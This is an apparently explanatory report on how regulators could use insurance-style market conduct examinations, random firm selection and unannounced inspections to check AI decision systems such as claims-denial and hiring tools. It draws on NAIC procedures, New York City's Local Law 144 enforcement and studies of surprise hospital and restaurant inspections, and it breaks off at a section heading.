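# What unannounced regulatory examinations can reveal about deployed AI decision systems

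## What a market conduct examination is and how it could apply to AI decisions

A market conduct examination is a regulator's review of how an insurance company treats its customers. Examiners look at how the company sells policies, sets prices, turns people down and pays claims. They do much of this by reading a sample of individual files and comparing what the company did with what the law and the policy required. US states have run such examinations for about half a century. Regulators could use the same procedure to check software that makes decisions about people.

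Suppose a health insurer uses a model trained on its past claims to recommend paying or denying each new claim. In one year the model recommends 50,000 denials, about 200 every working day. An employee sees each recommendation and can overrule it before a letter goes to the patient. Some patients appeal, a few complain to the state, and most do neither. The state's insurance department wants to know how many of those claims the insurer should have paid. It can't read them all, because at half an hour a file that would take one examiner about twelve years.

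The insurer in this case runs an AI decision system, meaning software with a learned model that makes or strongly shapes decisions about individual people, together with the staff and rules around it. Besides the model, the system includes the employee who can overrule it, the medical guidelines and the standard denial letter, and the patient experiences only what they all produce together. Systems that refuse loans or screen job applicants also fit this definition.

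### Who examines insurers

In the United States, the states regulate insurance. Each state has an insurance department under a commissioner or director, and almost every state licenses more than 1,000 insurers. The departments coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), whose members are the chief insurance regulators of the states, the District of Columbia and the US territories. The 2017 edition of NAIC's *Market Regulation Handbook* is openly available and describes the examination procedure in full. The handbook is only a guide until a state adopts it as its procedure.

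A market conduct examination looks at how a company treats its customers, while a solvency examination, which regulators call a financial examination, establishes whether the company has the money to meet its obligations. A company either holds the surplus the law requires or it does not, so other states can largely rely on the home state's solvency examination. Treatment of customers varies more from state to state. A company may pay promptly in one state and slowly in the next, and, as the NAIC observes, a good record elsewhere doesn't help the person still waiting. The Missouri Department of Commerce and Insurance calls the two examinations separate and distinct in its rules, though both may take place at the same time.

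NAIC cautions that how a company treats its customers is mostly a systematic result of policies that managers set nationally or regionally. An insurer that ran one AI model in thirty states would be an extreme case, because the same faulty recommendation would appear in all thirty, though it might break the law in only some.

States did little market conduct examination before the 1970s. According to PwC's *Insurance Market Conduct Examination Public Policy Review* (2000), a draft study for a foundation that informs state legislators, examiners mainly checked that insurers charged the rates they had filed. Illinois began market conduct examinations in 1969, and Missouri and New Hampshire followed in 1972. McKinsey & Company, in a study for NAIC, then recommended separate staff and procedures for these examinations, and NAIC produced its first examiners' handbook. PwC found that after some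 thirty years of examinations, nobody had evaluated whether they were efficient or effective.

NAIC revises the handbook every year, so chapter numbers and details have changed since 2017. The revisions listed in NAIC's *2025 Release of the Market Regulation Handbook* (2025) concern life insurance, annuities and travel insurance, and do not change the order of an examination. Larger changes may follow from a working group that NAIC set up in 2026 to review the handbook, the approach to examinations and the oversight of outside vendors. By August, according to NAIC's *Market Regulation and Consumer Affairs (D) Committee Meeting Summary Report* (2026), the committee was on schedule to consider recommendations at that year's Fall National Meeting. Insurers also complain that states use the handbook inconsistently, according to *A New Playbook for Market Conduct* by the law firm Carlton Fields.

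### From a letter to an on-site examination

An examination is one way a department can respond to a suspected problem. NAIC sorts the options into contact with the company, examination, enforcement, and referral to a national working group of regulators. It stresses that an official may go straight to whichever option suits the problem, rather than treating them as a "ladder" to climb in order.

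In the imagined case, the department might start by writing to the insurer that complaints against it have risen. It might send written questions, known as interrogatories, about when the insurer introduced the model and who may overrule it. It might interview the head of claims, under oath if necessary. Or it might demand a data file listing every claim and check the payment dates against the legal deadline.

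If that is not enough, the department can examine the insurer. In a desk examination, examiners usually work at the department's offices from documents the insurer supplies. In an on-site examination, they go to the insurer's head office, or wherever it keeps its records, and see original documents and actual transactions. Either kind can target one area of business, such as claims. A comprehensive examination covers most or all of what the insurer does.

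Software blurs the difference between desk and on-site examinations. The logs of the insurer's model may be on a vendor's servers in another state, so visiting the insurer's office gives an examiner no better access to them. When records were on paper, on-site examiners could see the originals before anyone selected or copied them. For an AI decision system, the nearest equivalent is probably direct read access to the live records.

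Enforcement runs from an informal agreement, through repayment of customers and fines, to the loss of the company's licence.

Legislators have favored the milder options. The National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL) drafted the *Market Conduct Surveillance Model Law* (2006) for states to enact. Under it, a commissioner uses a targeted examination when less intrusive steps are not appropriate, and gives the insurer a chance to fix the problem before taking further action. NAIC likewise advises regulators to choose the least intrusive response that will resolve the problem. This approach is sensible when the insurer knows what its system is doing and answers candidly, but it works less well when the insurer does not know, which is a real possibility with a learned model. NAIC also warns that letters and interviews may be a poor choice for a company that has resisted them before.

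NCOIL and the Missouri Department of Commerce and Insurance both exclude settling one person's complaint from their definitions of a market conduct action. A department that gets one patient's claim paid has helped that patient but has learned very little about the other 49,999 patients.

### The stages of an examination

The procedure that NAIC sets out has many sub-steps and checklists, but the main sequence is short:

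1. The department chooses a firm. NAIC lists 19 possible reasons, among them a high number of complaints for the company's market share, a news report, a new management team and the mere passage of time since the last examination.
2. It gives the firm notice, normally at least 60 days. The letter sets out the scope, the period under review and the legal basis, and the company names a coordinator to deal with the examiners.
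3. It requests data in a specified format. In the imagined case this would be a table with a row for every claim in the period. The examiners validate the table before they rely on it.
4. The examiners draw a sample, as a rule at random, so that the company cannot pick the files and the result can stand for the rest.
5. They read the sampled files and compare each decision with the policy and the law.
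6. They put each apparent error to the company on a form that examiners call a "crit" sheet, short for criticism. It identifies the record, describes the problem and asks for a signature and a comment. The company may accept the error or explain it.
7. They report. The department delivers a draft within 60 days of finishing the examination, and the company has 30 days to comment. The department then has 30 days to resolve disagreements and prepare the final version, and the company another 30 to accept it or request a hearing. Examiners find facts; the department decides on any penalty.

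The periods in the last stage add up to 150 days. If the insurer kept using its model unchanged for that long, the model would recommend roughly 20,000 more denials before the report was final. A department that sees imminent harm can order a company to stop a practice without waiting, but the ordinary timetable suits an organisation that changes slowly and has people make its decisions.

The procedure also suits software rather well because NAIC wants examiners to concentrate on a company's general practices, not on random errors. A clerk may misread a single claim, but a model that misreads a particular billing code may do so wherever the code appears, and that is a general practice even if nobody intended it. Critics of market conduct examinations often allege that examiners dwell on technicalities and individual problems. NAIC replies that small technical errors can be a sign of weak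 controls. This reply seems stronger for models than for clerks, although a model's errors can also be too scattered for an examiner to recognise a pattern from a few dozen files.

The procedure also depends on legal powers. An insurer needs a state licence, state law gives examiners access to its records, and the department can bill the company for the work. An employer needs no licence to screen job applicants, so an agency that wanted to examine a hiring system would need some other legal right to the files and could not penalise the employer by revoking a licence.

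### Surprise as the exception

Most companies know well in advance that examiners are coming. The NAIC handbook distinguishes examinations that a statute requires at regular intervals, examinations for cause with prior notice, and "no-knock" examinations, which begin without notice. It reserves no-knock examinations for cases where a regulator believes that a warning would lead the company to destroy evidence or fabricate records to look compliant. It also lets examiners shorten or skip the notice where delay would harm policyholders.

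An unannounced examination therefore changes mainly the second stage in the list. Examiners still need data, a sample and somebody at the company to answer their criticisms. So a regulator thinking of using the procedure for AI must decide separately whether to check these systems by reading the decisions they have produced and whether to arrive without warning. It could sensibly do the first and never the second. Half a century of mostly announced examinations provides no evidence either way about what surprise would add.

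### Three activities that go by the name of audit

The word "audit" covers at least three activities, so an insurer may truthfully report that its model has passed an audit even if no outsider has looked at any denied claims.

A review of governance documents covers the company's policies, committee minutes, vendor contracts and validation reports. Insurance regulators already do this. NAIC considers a review of written policies and procedures a workable alternative to file sampling in some cases, and suggests adding a few files to check that staff follow the policies. Much of NAIC's new questionnaire on insurers' use of AI serves the same purpose. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) reports that 12 states were piloting the questionnaire in 2026. In the imagined case, the documents might include a rule that a nurse reads the medical record before any denial,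 but they cannot establish that a nurse did so.

To test a model in isolation, a tester might give it 1,000 claims for which doctors have already agreed on the right answer, and count its mistakes. Unlike someone reviewing old files, the tester controls the inputs, can repeat the run, and can try rare cases that have not come up yet. But a good score on test claims doesn't show what information the model received in daily use, which version was running in March, or what the staff did with its recommendations.

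In a market conduct examination, examiners review decisions that a firm has actually made about people. NAIC tells them to identify the company's practices themselves rather than rely on the company's description. For an AI decision system, they would read the decision file, which is everything recorded about one decision, including the inputs, the model version, the output, the reasons given, any human review and the outcome.

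A hypothetical fault shows the difference. An insurer's scanning software drops the second page of faxed medical records, so the model receives an incomplete record and recommends denial for missing documentation. The employee reviewing the claim sees the same incomplete record and agrees. The model's recommendation is correct given what it received. The governance documents are in order, and the model passes its test because the testers gave it complete records. To find the fault, someone has to take a denied claim and compare what the doctor sent with what reached the model, which would reveal the missing page within minutes.

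Only this kind of examination can establish how many of the insurer's actual denials were wrong and which patients it must repay. Examiners can also use the files to check whether the employee opened the patient's record or approved forty denials in a minute, and whether the letter gave the patient the insurer's real reason for the denial.

Decision files also have limits. They describe past decisions, and the insurer may have replaced the model since then. They seldom explain why a model produced a given output. A sample of denials omits claims the insurer wrongly paid and patients who gave up before filing a claim. The insurer also creates and keeps the files, so they will show the model version or the time an employee spent on a claim only if the insurer's system recorded that information.

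## Choosing which firms and systems to examine

State insurance departments examine only a few of their state's insurers in a year, so they use market analysis to narrow down which ones to examine. Staff compare insurers using information the department already holds and look for companies that stand out.

NCOIL's model law allows a department to conduct a targeted examination only if market analysis shows a material cause, such as a pattern of violations, a high rate of confirmed complaints or a worrying figure in an insurer's annual return. The law also requires departments to publish their less common sources of information at least once a year, before using them, so an insurer can find out in advance much of what regulators watch.

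### What insurance regulators look at

Complaints are the most familiar signal. They cost the department little to collect, and each one arrives with somebody's account of what happened.

Insurers file a Market Conduct Annual Statement, separate from their financial accounts, that reports how they dealt with customers in each state and line of business. It includes how many claims they received, how many they closed without payment and how long they took to pay. If most home insurers in a state close about a quarter of claims without payment and one closes nearly half, an analyst has reason to ask why, though there may be a good explanation, such as high deductibles. The statement's weaknesses are that insurers compile it themselves and file it after the year has ended. A model that began denying claims in January would not affect the filed figures for more than a year. By then the insurer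 in the imagined case would have denied over 50,000 claims.

Analysts also look at market share, because a bad practice at a large company reaches more people, and at growth, because a company that grows fast may have more customers than its claims staff can serve. A change in business practice, such as a new line of insurance or a new claims contractor, is another reason to examine a company.

Examination reports from other states can also help a commissioner choose which insurers to examine. NCOIL would let a commissioner accept another state's report instead of examining the insurer again, if the two states have similar laws and the examination took place within the past three years. But the insurer may have replaced its model several times since then, so an old report of good conduct is weak evidence about the current model. A recent report of violations is more useful, because the same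 model is probably making recommendations in both states.

Finally, a department may examine a company because nobody has done so for a long time. Unlike the other signals, this one doesn't depend on something looking unusual.

### The complaint index

Big companies get more complaints than small ones, so a raw count mostly measures size. Regulators correct for this with the complaint index:

complaint index = firm's share of all complaints ÷ firm's share of all premium

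An insurer with 12 percent of the complaints and 4 percent of the premium has a complaint index of 12 ÷ 4 = 3.0. An index of 1.0 is average, so this insurer gets three times as many complaints as expected for its size.

Premium is an imperfect measure of size. Two insurers may each collect $20 million, one from 10,000 policies at $2,000 and the other from 40,000 policies at $500. The second has four times as many customers who might complain. That is one reason to calculate the index separately for each line of business, as NCOIL requires.

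The index is also unreliable for small firms. Suppose a department receives 1,000 complaints about health insurers in a year. An insurer with 4 percent of the market should get about 40. If it gets 120, its index is 3.0, and chance is not a believable explanation. An insurer with 0.1 percent of the market should get about one. If complaints arrive independently, it has about an 8 percent chance of getting three or more through luck alone, which would give it an index of at least 3.0. Among 200 insurers of that size, about 16 would reach that level by chance in a typical year.

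Analysts therefore read the index together with its history. An insurer that has stayed at 3.0 for five years may simply sell a product that annoys people. One that rose from 1.0 to 3.0 in a year has probably changed something, and the analyst can try to find out what.

The type of complaint helps too. Sixty complaints about slow payment suggest that the insurer has too few staff, whereas sixty about denials for the same reason suggest a faulty rule or model. NCOIL counts only material complaints that the department has confirmed, which excludes complaints without merit but also justified ones that nobody had the time or records to confirm.

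The index cannot detect a fault that raises complaints at every insurer by the same proportion, because it compares insurers only with each other and its average, weighted by market share, is always 1.0. If every insurer in a state licensed the same claims model and complaints tripled at all of them, every insurer's index would stay the same. A department worried about shared software also needs to track the total number of complaints.

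### How many wrong decisions become complaints

The index is a fair guide to misconduct only if wronged customers complain at roughly the same rate everywhere, which is doubtful with AI decision systems. The journalist Hilke Schellmann told Columbia News Service that applicants rejected by hiring software are "none the wiser" because they get a rejection or hear nothing and don't know why (*City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*). Even applicants who know that software made the decision can't see how it treated everyone else. If it marks down graduates of women's colleges, each graduate sees only their own rejection, and only someone with all the files can see the pattern. Where the loss is small, people may also reasonably decide that complaining isn't worth the time.

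In a hypothetical example, two insurers have equal market shares. Insurer A's model denies expensive operations, and insurer B's denies $40 laboratory bills. An employer uses a model to screen job applicants.

| | Insurer A | Insurer B | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People refused | 50,000 | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| Wrongly refused | 5,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Of those, suspect an error | 1,000 (20%) | 500 (5%) | 40 (2%) |
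| Of those, complain to a regulator | 100 (10%) | 25 (5%) | 4 (10%) |

Insurer B makes twice as many wrong decisions as insurer A, yet A's complaint index is four times as high. A department that followed the index would examine the wrong company first. The employer has wronged 2,000 people and would hardly appear in the statistics. (The table leaves out people who complain about correct refusals, who would blur the picture further.)

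Complaints are still useful. A model tends to repeat its mistakes, so one complaint about it can represent thousands of identical cases, which one complaint about a careless clerk usually can't. In the earlier example of the scanner that dropped the second page of every fax, a single patient whose doctor had kept the original could have exposed the fault. So a department should read complaints about automated decisions closely even when there are very few, and should not take a low number as reassurance.

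### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City relied on complaints to enforce one of the first laws on AI decision systems. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that employers use to screen job candidates or choose people for promotion. Employers must have an independent auditor test the software for bias every year by comparing how often it selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the software. Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day.

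The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. Its spokesman said that complaints drove enforcement and that the department had received none, according to *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (NYSSCPA, 2024). In June 2025, Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the commissioner, told the City Council that the number of complaints was still not significant, that her agency was not expert in AI, and that it had received no new resources for the law (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

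In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published an audit of the agency's first two years of enforcement. The agency received two complaints about hiring tools in that time, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026), an AI-assisted local news report. The lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, say there were "very few" complaints.

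Part of the explanation was how 311, the city's general information line, handled complaints. The auditors called it posing as people with a complaint about a hiring tool, and an operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that three quarters of the calls never reached the agency. At that rate, the agency would have received only one of the four complaints in the table.

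But bad call routing can't be the main reason, because New Yorkers complain to this agency about other things. DCWP's *Worker Protection Metrics* lists 2,494 complaints under its worker protection laws in 2025, with no separate line for Local Law 144. Freelancers made 829 of them, mostly about payment. Unlike a freelancer who hasn't been paid, an applicant can't easily know there is something to complain about if the employer never mentioned using a tool.

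The agency had also reviewed 32 companies without waiting for complaints, and found one problem. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, involving the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who conducted them, the data and the public posting. The difference suggests that choosing the right firms achieves little if the review is superficial. According to DLA Piper, the agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

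The 17 are potential problems, and one company may account for several, so these numbers don't give a rate of violation. The 32 companies also weren't chosen at random. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the companies came from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. Those lists covered only employers that had already published a bias audit, so they could not have included an employer that ignored the law altogether.

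*Null Compliance* (2024) indicates how many employers were missing. Its 155 student investigators searched for the required documents from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5 percent had posted an audit. The rest were not necessarily breaking the law. Some presumably used no such tool. Others may have decided that theirs fell outside the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule human judgment. The employer makes that assessment itself, and an outsider can't tell whether an employer that posted nothing has complied. The researchers call this "null compliance".

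They also found that nearly all the posted audits reported ratios above 0.8, meaning that the tool selected each group more than 80 percent as often as the group it selected most. US regulators have long used a ratio below 0.8 as a rule of thumb for possible discrimination. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have found reasons not to publish. A regulator who looks only at employers that publish can't distinguish these explanations either.

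Timko and Schmidt report that the agency accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the technology office and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. It declined to study why there were so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this carries little weight because the agency had almost no way to obtain such evidence.

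Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the agency in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and a focus on algorithmic decisions. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how these tools affect employees. A bill that Council Member Julie Won introduced in May would create an AI oversight office with an online complaint portal. The portal would help callers whom 311 misdirected, but applicants who don't know that software rejected them would have no reason to visit it.

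### Signals from the system itself

An AI decision system produces records that a regulator could use to choose which firms to examine, without waiting for complaints. The most useful may be the date of each new model version. Suppose an insurer's denial rate rises from 10 to 14 percent. If the rise is spread over a year, it could have many causes, such as a change in the treatments patients seek. If it happens in the week the insurer installed a new version, the regulator has good reason to suspect the software. The new denials may still be correct, because the old version may have approved claims it should have denied, and the regulator would have to read the files to find out. The regulator would also want the dates of smaller changes, such as a new threshold for recommending denial or a cut in the number of employees who review recommendations.

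Appeals are another signal. Suppose patients appeal 1,000 of the insurer's 50,000 denials and win 700 times. If each reversal corrected a mistake, at least 700 denials, or 1.4 percent, were wrong. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so examiners can't apply the 70 percent success rate to all 50,000 denials, and the true number of wrong denials could be almost anywhere above 700. A high success rate is a good reason to sample the denials that nobody appealed.

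The rate at which appeals succeed is more informative alongside the override rate, which is how often the employee who sees a recommendation rejects it. Either rate alone might have an innocent explanation, but if employees reject 1 in 1,000 recommendations and 700 in 1,000 appeals succeed, the employees' review is probably catching few errors.

When examiners find a fault in a vendor's model at one insurer, every other insurer that licenses the model also becomes a candidate for examination, regardless of its complaint index. NCOIL lets a commissioner schedule several examinations together when insurers appear to share an unlawful practice.

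Each of these signals depends on records that the firm keeps and hands over. If a regulator announces that a sudden jump in denials will trigger an examination, a firm can avoid one by introducing its new model one region at a time. A firm that doesn't log overrides has no override rate to report, though the regulator could reasonably treat the missing records as a reason to examine the firm.

### Choosing some firms at random

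A regulator that chooses firms only by warning signs such as complaints will never learn how well those signs predict violations. If examiners visit the 20 insurers with the most complaints and find violations at 15, they still don't know whether the violation rate among the other insurers is 5 percent or 75 percent. The next year, they will probably examine the same kind of company again.

Random selection solves this. Suppose 200 insurers in a state use AI to handle claims, and the department examines 20 of them, chosen at random. If five of them are breaking the law, the best estimate for all 200 is 25 percent. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors would average out to zero over many such draws. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 9 to 49 percent, but even an estimate this rough would have been more useful to New York than two complaints.

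The department can also use the random group to test the complaint index. If firms with a low index break the law as often as firms with a high one, the department should stop relying on the index. Random selection also reaches firms that nobody complains about. An employer can keep complaints down by telling applicants nothing, but that does not lower its chance of being selected at random.

A department might reasonably give an insurer that makes a million decisions a year ten times the chance of being examined as one that makes 100,000, because more people are at risk. To estimate the share of firms breaking the law, it would then count each large insurer it examined one tenth as much as each small one.

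Random selection means examiners spend time at firms that are probably behaving well while they have tips about others. Few regulators would therefore want to choose every firm at random, and research on better targeting suggests that signals can be improved. A department able to examine ten systems a year might choose eight based on signals and two at random. After five years it would have examined only ten randomly chosen firms, and even if all ten were clean, as many as a quarter of all firms could still be breaking the law.

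Whatever the split, the department has to keep the two groups separate in its statistics, because a rate calculated from both together describes neither group. A District of Columbia wage law, *D.C. Code § 32-1007.01* (2016), already requires the city to report separately how many employers it inspected because of complaints and how many it inspected in random audits.

NCOIL's model law allows little random selection. A targeted examination needs a cause, which random selection does not provide. A comprehensive examination needs no cause, but it applies only to insurers based in the state, and no more than once every three years. A state that followed the model would probably have to amend its law to check the claims software of randomly chosen insurers, including those based elsewhere.

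A lottery also requires a list of eligible firms. Insurance departments have one, because every insurer needs a licence. New York City has no register of employers that use hiring software, and it doesn't have a complete inventory of the AI tools in its own agencies either, the Comptroller found, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city could draw from all employers above a certain size and begin by asking each one chosen whether it uses such a tool, and how. The commissioner can issue subpoenas, so an employer could not simply ignore the question, and the city would begin to learn which of the silent employers had a lawful reason not to report.

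## Do surprise inspections find more violations?

After choosing a firm to examine, a regulator has to decide whether to warn it. The little research on how a warning changes what inspectors find comes mostly from health care and restaurants. *Unannounced, compared with announced inspections* (Klerks, Ketelaars and Robben, 2013) searched the scientific literature and found three relevant articles. *Short-Notice and Unannounced Survey Methods* (Hinchcliff, Glennie and colleagues, 2017) screened 54 papers on the accreditation of health services and kept four, one of which was only the plan for another of the four.

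A regulator can't tell whether surprise inspections find more violations by comparing its own announced and unannounced inspections. NAIC, for example, reserves surprise inspections for suspect companies, which probably have more violations whether or not anyone warns them. Researchers avoid this problem by assigning announced and unannounced inspections at random, or by comparing the same establishment with itself on different days.

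### A randomised trial in Danish hospitals

The strongest study took place in Denmark, where every public hospital had to undergo periodic checks against national standards by outside clinicians called surveyors. Hospitals knew the dates in advance, and critics said the surveyors saw an "arranged reality". The institute that ran this accreditation programme wanted to know whether it should stop announcing its visits.

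*Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) describes the trial that followed, in which 23 of Denmark's 30 public hospitals took part. The researchers randomly assigned 12 hospitals to unannounced surveys and 11 to announced ones. At each hospital, a doctor and a nurse spent two days on the wards and rated how consistently staff met 113 performance indicators, on matters such as identifying patients and reacting to test results. This produced 16,202 usable ratings, about 700 per hospital. According to the trial's published plan, *Unannounced or announced periodic hospital surveys* (Simonsen, Olesen and colleagues, 2015), 102 of the indicators tested whether staff carried out a procedure in practice, and only four tested whether the hospital had written one.

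A hospital that knows it will get a surprise visit can stay on its guard, so the organisers misled all 23 hospitals. They gave each one a date for a meeting with its managers. Such a meeting normally comes straight after a survey, so every hospital assumed that the surveyors would arrive two days before it. The surveyors did so in the announced group, but they arrived about three months early in the unannounced group. The researchers kept the group assignments in a locked cabinet, and they scheduled most of the visits within a short period so that hospitals could not warn each other.

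The surveyors were not deceived and knew by the time they arrived which kind of visit they were making. Only some of them expected surprise visits to reveal more. The researchers assigned them to teams at random, which should have prevented their expectations from favouring one group.

Surveyors rated hospitals as less than fully compliant in 340 of 8,519 ratings (4.0 percent) in the unannounced group and 271 of 7,683 (3.5 percent) in the announced group. After adjusting for the mix of indicators, Ehlers and colleagues estimated that unannounced inspections found 0.6 percentage points more non-compliance, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.31 points less to 2.51 points more. Their abstract puts the minus sign on non-compliance, which would mean that unannounced inspections found less of it, but their tables show that the sign belongs to compliance. The difference could easily be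 due to chance. The same was true for six standards that matter most for patient safety, where surveyors found problems in 2.6 percent of ratings without notice and 1.9 percent with it.

Denmark kept announcing its surveys.

### How much the Danish result rules out

The organisers designed the trial to detect a rise in non-compliance from 5 percent to 10 percent. The published interval ends at 2.51 percentage points, so it excludes a gap of 5 points but not smaller gaps that a regulator would care about. Announced surveys found non-compliance in only 3.5 percent of ratings, so an extra 2.51 points would mean about 70 percent more violations. The trial is therefore compatible with surprise making either no difference or a large relative difference to a small number of violations.

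The interval may also be too narrow. A well-run hospital tends to do well on most indicators, so the 700th rating from one hospital adds less information than the first rating from another. Statisticians measure this likeness with the intra-cluster correlation, which is 0 if ratings from one hospital are no more alike than ratings from different hospitals, and 1 if they are identical. The organisers assumed a correlation of 0.01 and found 0.11. If a hospital provides *n* ratings with a correlation of *r*, they are worth this many independent ones:

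*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

For 700 ratings, that comes to 88 under the organisers' assumption and 9 under what they found.

By the same formula, the interval should extend about 5 points either side of the estimate, which would no longer exclude the gap the trial was looking for. The published interval extends less than 2 points either side. Ehlers and colleagues obtained it by repeatedly resampling the 23 hospitals, but their calculation worked for only 78 of the 100 resamples. The interval may still be right, because a correlation of 0.11 on a different statistical scale would fit it quite well. But its exact limits are less reliable than their two decimal places suggest.

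A bigger problem is that the announced hospitals had little reason to prepare. To recruit them, the organisers had promised that the results would not be made public or affect accreditation. Danish doctors were already complaining that preparing for surveys took time away from patients, so a manager might sensibly have skipped it. In that case, both groups received much the same survey. Ehlers and colleagues had heard rumours that hospitals agreed not to prepare, but could not confirm them. They point out that politicians took a strong interest in accreditation results, and think the strategy would probably have required all the hospitals in a region to cooperate. That seems too strict, since a hospital could decide on its own not to prepare.

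Simonsen and colleagues also worried that hospitals in the announced group might not have believed the date they were given. Over 96 percent of ratings were at the top grade, so there may have been little to hide.

So the Danish trial is good evidence that dropping advance notice would not have greatly changed a fairly gentle programme in well-run public hospitals, but it is weak evidence about inspections that can end in a fine.

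### Smaller comparisons in health and child care

Klerks and colleagues inspected Dutch nursing homes without notice and later inspected the same homes with notice. The unannounced inspections did not reveal more risks, or different ones. They gave inspectors a better view of residents' care, while announced inspections worked better for judging how a home was organised. The comparison is hard to interpret because the unannounced inspection always came first. A home might have corrected problems after that visit, leaving fewer to find at the announced one, but returning inspectors also knew where to look.

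Two Australian accreditation agencies tried giving two days' notice of surveys to 20 healthcare organisations and 7 general practices that had volunteered. The usual notice was four months for the organisations and a year for the practices. *An empirical test of short notice surveys in two accreditation programmes* (Greenfield, Moldovan and colleagues) compared the results with each participant's most recent ordinary survey. Ratings were similar overall, but at short notice more participants fell below the threshold for accreditation, and surveyors judged clinical work, though not administration, more harshly than before.

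This pilot was much weaker than the Danish trial. It had no random assignment, the two surveys took place at different times, and the agencies had specially trained the surveyors for the short-notice visits. Simonsen and colleagues report a p-value of 0.044 for the drop in ratings, which is only just statistically significant by the usual standard. But the Australian comparison was more realistic in one respect, because the earlier surveys were real ones with accreditation at stake, which gave participants a reason to look their best.

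An American study of child care centres (Fiene, 1996) suggests that weaker centres benefit most from advance notice. According to Hinchcliff and colleagues, inspectors paid unannounced visits to a random sample of centres that had had an announced inspection within the previous six months. Centres that had done well the first time did about as well again, but those that had done poorly did even worse. Chance alone would tend to raise the poor scores on a second visit, because some of those centres had merely been unlucky on the first. Fiene concluded that unannounced inspections were worth using on the weaker centres but probably inefficient to use on all centres.

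### Restaurants that could see the inspector coming

Restaurant inspectors in the United States usually arrive without warning, but when an inspector visits several outlets in a food court, staff at the second can watch the first inspection and start cleaning. The economist Matthew Makofske used these accidental warnings to measure the effect of short notice.

Makofske (2018), in *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance*, studied 9,545 inspections of 1,913 outlets in Los Angeles County. Each outlet shared a site with others and was inspected alone on some days and as one of several on others. When an outlet was inspected alone, the inspector found 7.75 percent more violations, and 16.27 percent more of the most serious kind. The absolute difference was modest, about 0.28 violations on top of an average of 3.59, but the method probably understates the effect of surprise. The county recorded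 the dates of inspections but not the times, so the days with several inspections include outlets that the inspector reached first and that had no warning either.

Las Vegas records inspection times. *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises* (Makofske, 2020) uses them to separate the first restaurant inspected on each visit to a site from the later ones, across 8,375 inspections of 1,312 restaurants between 2014 and early 2020. The later restaurants were inspected an average of 84 minutes after the inspector arrived at the site.

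Restaurants inspected first received 46 percent more penalty points than restaurants inspected later. Most of that gap arose because the restaurants that tended to be inspected first also tended to be worse, not because the later ones had warning. When Makofske compared each restaurant only with itself and accounted for the inspector and the time of the visit, the gap shrank to 21 percent. Inspectors also found 31 percent more critical violations, such as unwashed hands and food at unsafe temperatures, when a restaurant was inspected first.

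If the warning caused the difference, it should appear mainly in faults that staff can put right within an hour or two. Makofske therefore sorted the violations by how quickly a restaurant could fix them:

| Type of violation | Examples | Increase when the restaurant came first |
|---|---|---|
| Staff not following procedures | Hand washing, cooking temperatures, reuse of single-use items | 26% |
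| All quickly fixable faults, including those above | Dirty food surfaces, badly stored food | 18% |
| Faults that take longer than a day to fix | Pests, plumbing, refrigeration equipment | 5%, possibly zero |

We would expect this pattern if staff used the warning to tidy up. But the 95 percent confidence interval in the last row runs from about 16 percent fewer violations to 26 percent more, so the data do not firmly establish that the slow faults followed a different pattern from the quick ones.

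The Las Vegas gap barely changed when Makofske allowed for each restaurant's previous score, which suggests it doesn't arise because inspectors start with the restaurant they trust least. It also held up among inspections early in an inspector's shift, when tiredness should matter little, so it probably doesn't arise because inspectors get tired and miss things later in the day. Neither explanation would obviously produce more hand-washing violations without also producing more plumbing violations.

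These results also matter for the many agencies that return sooner to firms that did badly last time. Makofske warns that if some firms can see inspections coming, an agency may concentrate on those that are worst at spotting inspectors and leave alone others with dirtier kitchens. Las Vegas occasionally avoided the problem by having several inspectors start at the same time at a large site.

### What happened when inspectors made appointments

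In May 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, Maricopa County in Arizona began inspecting some food establishments by video call and by appointment. These establishments served or were close to vulnerable people, such as those in hospitals and nursing homes. Inspectors continued to make surprise visits to most other establishments, which *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence* (Makofske, 2024) uses as a comparison group.

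The video inspections detected 41 percent fewer violations overall. Some of that drop was surely due to the camera, since an inspector on video cannot look behind the fridge. To isolate the effect of the appointment, Makofske looked at five violations that inspectors detect with a formal test in both formats, using a thermometer or strips that measure the strength of a cleaning solution. Detections of these five fell by 53 percent, which means surprise visits had been finding about twice as many. The drop appeared almost entirely at the first video inspection and vanished when inspectors returned in person, so kitchens seem to have learned immediately how to take advantage of an appointment.

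The tests do not remove every difference between the formats, so part of the 53 percent may reflect who carried out the test. On a video call, an employee held the thermometer and could perhaps steer the inspector towards the better fridge. The effect is still the largest in this literature, and it comes from the setting where firms had the clearest warning and the easiest faults to correct.

### Drug factories abroad

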